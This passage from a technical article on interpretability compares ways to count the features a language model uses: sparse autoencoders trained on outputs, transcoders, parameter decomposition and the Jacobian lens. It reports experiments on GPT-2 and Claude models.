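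The estimate is less reliable for large edits. When Guo and colleagues steered with five times a latent's maximum natural value, the estimate was off by more than half for most latents. It also doesn't solve the counting problem, because it ranks latents by effect and the analyst must still choose the cut-off. For the two latents that back each other up, both gradients are zero.

### Dictionaries trained on the model's output

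Instead of training an SAE first and looking for inert latents afterwards, one can train it to preserve what affects the output. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, replaced the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and ran the remaining layers as usual. If y is the original prediction and ŷ the one after the replacement, training minimises

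KL(ŷ, y) + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the KL divergence, which measures how much the two predicted distributions differ. The second is the usual penalty on activity. The model's own weights stay fixed.

This end-to-end SAE doesn't have to reproduce the activation, so the later layers may reach the right prediction through computations the model doesn't normally perform. Its latents also differed considerably between training runs with different seeds. Braun and colleagues therefore trained a second version, here called the downstream SAE, whose objective also includes the reconstruction error at every later layer. The downstream SAE's latents were much more consistent across seeds.

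The comparison below uses GPT-2. Every SAE started with 46,080 latents, and a latent counts as live if it fired at least once in 500,000 tokens. Within each layer, the two SAEs have roughly similar effects on the model's prediction loss.

| Layer | SAE | L0 | Live latents | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Standard | 73.5 | 41,000 | 0.016 |
| 2 | Downstream | 36.2 | 18,000 | 0.015 |
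| 6 | Standard | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.144 |
| 6 | Downstream | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.124 |
| 10 | Standard | 162.7 | 33,000 | 0.122 |
| 10 | Downstream | 70.2 | 25,000 | 0.144 |

In layers 2 and 6, the downstream SAE preserves the predictions slightly better, with about half as many latents active at once and far fewer live latents in total. The layer 10 comparison is less clear because the downstream SAE also has a higher loss.

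To see where the extra latents lie, Braun and colleagues mapped each layer's latents, placing those with similar directions close together. One region of the layer 10 map contained 593 latents from the standard SAE and only 2 from the downstream one. The 593 had no obvious common meaning, but they all pointed away from the first principal component of the activations. This component nearly matches the direction in which the first token of a text has extremely large activations.

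The team then tested how much the component matters at later tokens by replacing its value with one from a different text. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.01, the lowest among the first 30 principal components. The exact value therefore has almost no effect on predictions at those tokens, but a standard SAE still reproduces it because any inaccuracy adds to the squared error, as noise did in the two-Gaussian example.

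This doesn't prove that the 593 latents are inert, because the experiment changed the component and not the latents. They point only partly away from the component, and some are individually interpretable, so they could also carry information that the model uses. The region also accounts for only 591 of the roughly 8,000 additional live latents in the standard SAE.

Other regions suggest that training on the output gives some distinctions more latents and others fewer, rather than only removing latents. In layer 6, the downstream SAE had 3 latents in a region associated with words that open a new sentence, such as "Moreover", while the standard SAE had 67. In another region, where most latents fired on the marker between documents, the downstream SAE had 48 and the standard SAE had 2.

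The number of live latents in a downstream SAE, such as the 15,000 in layer 6, partly reflects the training settings, so it is still not a count of the features the model uses. Braun and colleagues found that, for all the SAE types, a larger initial dictionary left more live latents and a higher learning rate left fewer.

### Replacing part of the model

An SAE describes an activation, while a transcoder describes what one part of the model computes from it. Shi and colleagues group transcoders with other methods that replace a sublayer by a sparse approximation. A transcoder typically reads the input to a feedforward sublayer and predicts its output. With M(h) for the sublayer's output, it minimises

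‖M(h) − Wz − c‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The latents z still depend on the input h, but they no longer have to reconstruct it, so a feature that the sublayer doesn't use needs no latent. In the library example, a transcoder for a sublayer that reads only the second dimension could use just two latents, one for "asks a question" and one for "names a book", while an SAE would need five to describe the same activation.

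The count of two latents applies only to that sublayer. Another sublayer may use the features that this one ignores, and several may use the same feature. If four consecutive sublayers strengthen the same output, four separate transcoders need one latent each. A cross-layer transcoder, in which a latent can contribute to the outputs of several layers, could represent all four steps with one latent. The number of latents for the whole model therefore depends on whether the analyst treats these steps as one mechanism or four.

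Transcoders make errors, which can accumulate when transcoders replace sublayers throughout a model. A count of their latents omits any computation they fail to capture. The count may also include latents for parts of a sublayer's output that hardly affect the final prediction, because the training objective, like that of a standard SAE, weights all squared error equally.

### Splitting the weights

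Parameter decomposition splits a model's trained weights into components, whereas an SAE splits its activations. In an early version, attribution-based parameter decomposition, the components must add up to the original weights, each input should require as few of them as possible, and each component should be simple. The simplest non-zero component of a weight matrix has rank one, meaning it reads from one direction and writes to one direction.

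The pentagon of five features in a two-dimensional layer shows how these requirements produce a count. The layer's weights form a matrix with two rows, one per neuron, and five columns, one per feature. Suppose each feature is present on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, and no feature's direction lies exactly along a neuron's axis. The analyst allows up to 20 components.

| How the components divide the matrix | Non-zero components | Average number that an input needs |
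|---|---|---|
| The whole matrix as one component | 1 | 0.23 |
| One component per neuron | 2 | 0.45 |
| One component per feature | 5 | 0.25 |
| One per feature, with one of them split into equal halves | 6 | 0.30 |

The whole matrix has the lowest average but isn't simple, because its rank is two. Among the divisions into rank-one components, the division with one component per feature has the lowest average. The other 15 components are then unused, and the analyst can delete them. This leaves five components, although the layer has only two dimensions.

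Splitting a component in half raises the average because an input that needs the feature needs both halves. Splitting a latent doesn't raise an SAE's activity penalty in this way, so the SAE in the library example could end up with three identical latents for capitals.

The methods differ in how they identify the components an input needs. The attribution-based version estimates each component's contribution from gradients, which can fail when one component can compensate for the loss of another. A successor, stochastic parameter decomposition, learns to predict the needed components and multiplies the others by random numbers between 0 and 1. The output should remain correct whatever the random numbers are.

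Partial removal is a stricter test than complete removal. Suppose someone adds a component that produces the right output whenever the first two features appear together, and a second component equal to its negative. The two cancel, so the components still sum to the original weights. With complete removal, the new component could replace two others on those inputs, much as a composed latent lowers L0 in an SAE. Partial removal usually shrinks the new component and its negative by different amounts, so they no longer cancel on other inputs and the output is wrong.

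Even this test doesn't always give one component per feature. In the library example, suppose the next layer has two neurons that compute ReLU(h₂) and ReLU(−h₂), where h₂ is "asks a question" minus "names a book". One rank-one component can contain both neurons' weights, or each neuron can have its own component. Exactly one of the two features is present in 42% of messages, so messages need 0.42 components on average either way, and the analyst could count one component or two for the same two features.

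Parameter decomposition counts operations, so a feature that a layer passes on unchanged may not need a component in that layer. Researchers first demonstrated both versions of the method on toy networks whose mechanisms they already knew. Those results are more comparable to SAE experiments on artificial data than to dictionaries for GPT-2 or Claude.

### One direction for each token

The Jacobian lens sets the dictionary size at one direction per token in the model's vocabulary. Gurnee and colleagues designed it to find concepts that a model is ready to put into words (*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026).

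They calculate how a small change to a layer's activation would affect the activations in the final layer, both at the same token and at later ones. The result is an n × n matrix of derivatives, called a Jacobian. Averaging it over token positions and 1,000 prompts gives a matrix J. The model scores each possible next token q using a fixed vector w_q, so the lens direction for that token is

v_q = Jᵀw_q

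Moving the activation a small distance along v_q tends to raise the score of token q, either at the current position or later in the text. Averaging over many contexts is meant to separate the model's general tendency to output a word from effects specific to one sentence.

For GPT-2, this dictionary would have 50,257 entries in every layer. The tokenizer sets this number, which isn't an estimate of F. One concept can have several entries, such as "big" and "bigger", while "prompt injection" has no entry of its own because it takes two tokens. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) shows that every token direction is a mixture of the same singular directions of J. There are at most n of these, and n is 768 for GPT-2. A larger vocabulary would add entries but no new independent ways to influence the output.

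Gurnee and colleagues estimated how many token directions are active at once. They rebuilt each activation by adding token directions one at a time, stopping when the next one improved the reconstruction less than the next direction from an equally large random set would. In the middle layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, they typically stopped at about 25 directions. Comparing against random directions makes this count less arbitrary than a number fixed in advance.

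But 25 active directions don't necessarily represent 25 concepts. When the model read a list of unrelated words, about six of the words read so far ranked among the lens's top 25 tokens in at least one middle layer, and only one or two did in any single layer. When all 80 words on the list belonged to one category, such as animals, nearly all of them soon ranked in the top 25 in at least one middle layer, including words the model hadn't read yet. The researchers interpret this as the model representing the category through many of its members, which an analyst could count as one active feature or as dozens.

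### A small part with a large effect

The same researchers tested how much the token directions affect what the model does. To obtain a direction for a concept, they asked the model to talk about it, recorded the activation just before the answer, and subtracted the average activation for 100 other concepts. They then approximated this direction with 16 token directions. This approximation, the verbal part, contained only 6 to 7% of the variance.

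In the first experiment, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. The researchers swapped the direction for its choice with the direction for another item, using either the verbal part or the remainder. They counted a swap as successful if the new item was then among the model's five most likely answers.

A second experiment used questions with an unstated intermediate step, such as how many legs a web-spinning animal has, where the model must first identify a spider. Swapping the token direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. For the systematic comparison, the researchers derived directions for the intermediate concepts from other prompts and split each direction using 25 token directions. Here a swap counted as successful only if it made the new answer the most likely one.

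| What the researchers swapped | Success at changing the named item | Success at changing the answer to a two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| Token directions | 88% | 60% |
| Verbal part of the concept's direction | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |

Variance is therefore a poor guide to what matters for these tasks. A dictionary could explain 90% of the variance and still miss most of the verbal part. In the two-step questions, the remainder also seems to work largely through the verbal part. Holding the relevant token directions at their original values reduced the remainder's success rate from 28% to 6%.

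The naming result is less surprising than it looks, because the method selects token directions for their effect on the model's output. The two-step questions are a better test because the model never outputs the intermediate concept. The naming experiment also rescaled every change to the same size. Before rescaling, a part with 6.5% of the variance is about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the comparison measures the effect per unit of length, not each part's contribution at its normal size.

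The main experiments all used Claude models, whose weights Anthropic doesn't release, so outside researchers can't repeat them directly. The lens needs only a model's weights and some text. *J-Space*, a blog post, reproduces a small example on an open model, but that is too little to independently test the success rates above.

### Idle in one task, used in another

A feature can be essential for one task and unnecessary for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model passages in a language such as Spanish and swapped the token direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French". The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The token direction for "Spanish" was about equally active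 in all three tasks.

An analyst who tested only text continuation would have concluded that this direction had no effect. The model still continued in Spanish, so it must have used other information about the language. It could represent the language twice, once for answering questions and once for writing. These representations count as one feature if the analyst counts properties of the text, and as two if the analyst counts the separate ways the model uses them.

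In a second case, the model was asked to continue a passage with regular line breaks. It broke the lines in roughly the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When asked how many characters a line had, the model answered 46, and the lens showed numbers. Swapping the lens directions for numbers in the forties with those for numbers in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not affect where the model broke lines. Here, a test on ordinary text would not even have found the directions active.

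The researchers also removed the ten most active token directions at each position, except those for words the model was about to output. The strongest version, which covered the most layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Counting the features a model uses therefore requires specifying the tasks, and adding tasks can raise the count but not lower it.

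Ordinary text is a particularly weak test for rare features. The 500,000 tokens that Braun and colleagues used to identify live latents have only about a 40% chance of containing a feature that occurs once in a million tokens. Even if the feature completely changed the model's answer when it occurred, ablating it would barely change the average loss.
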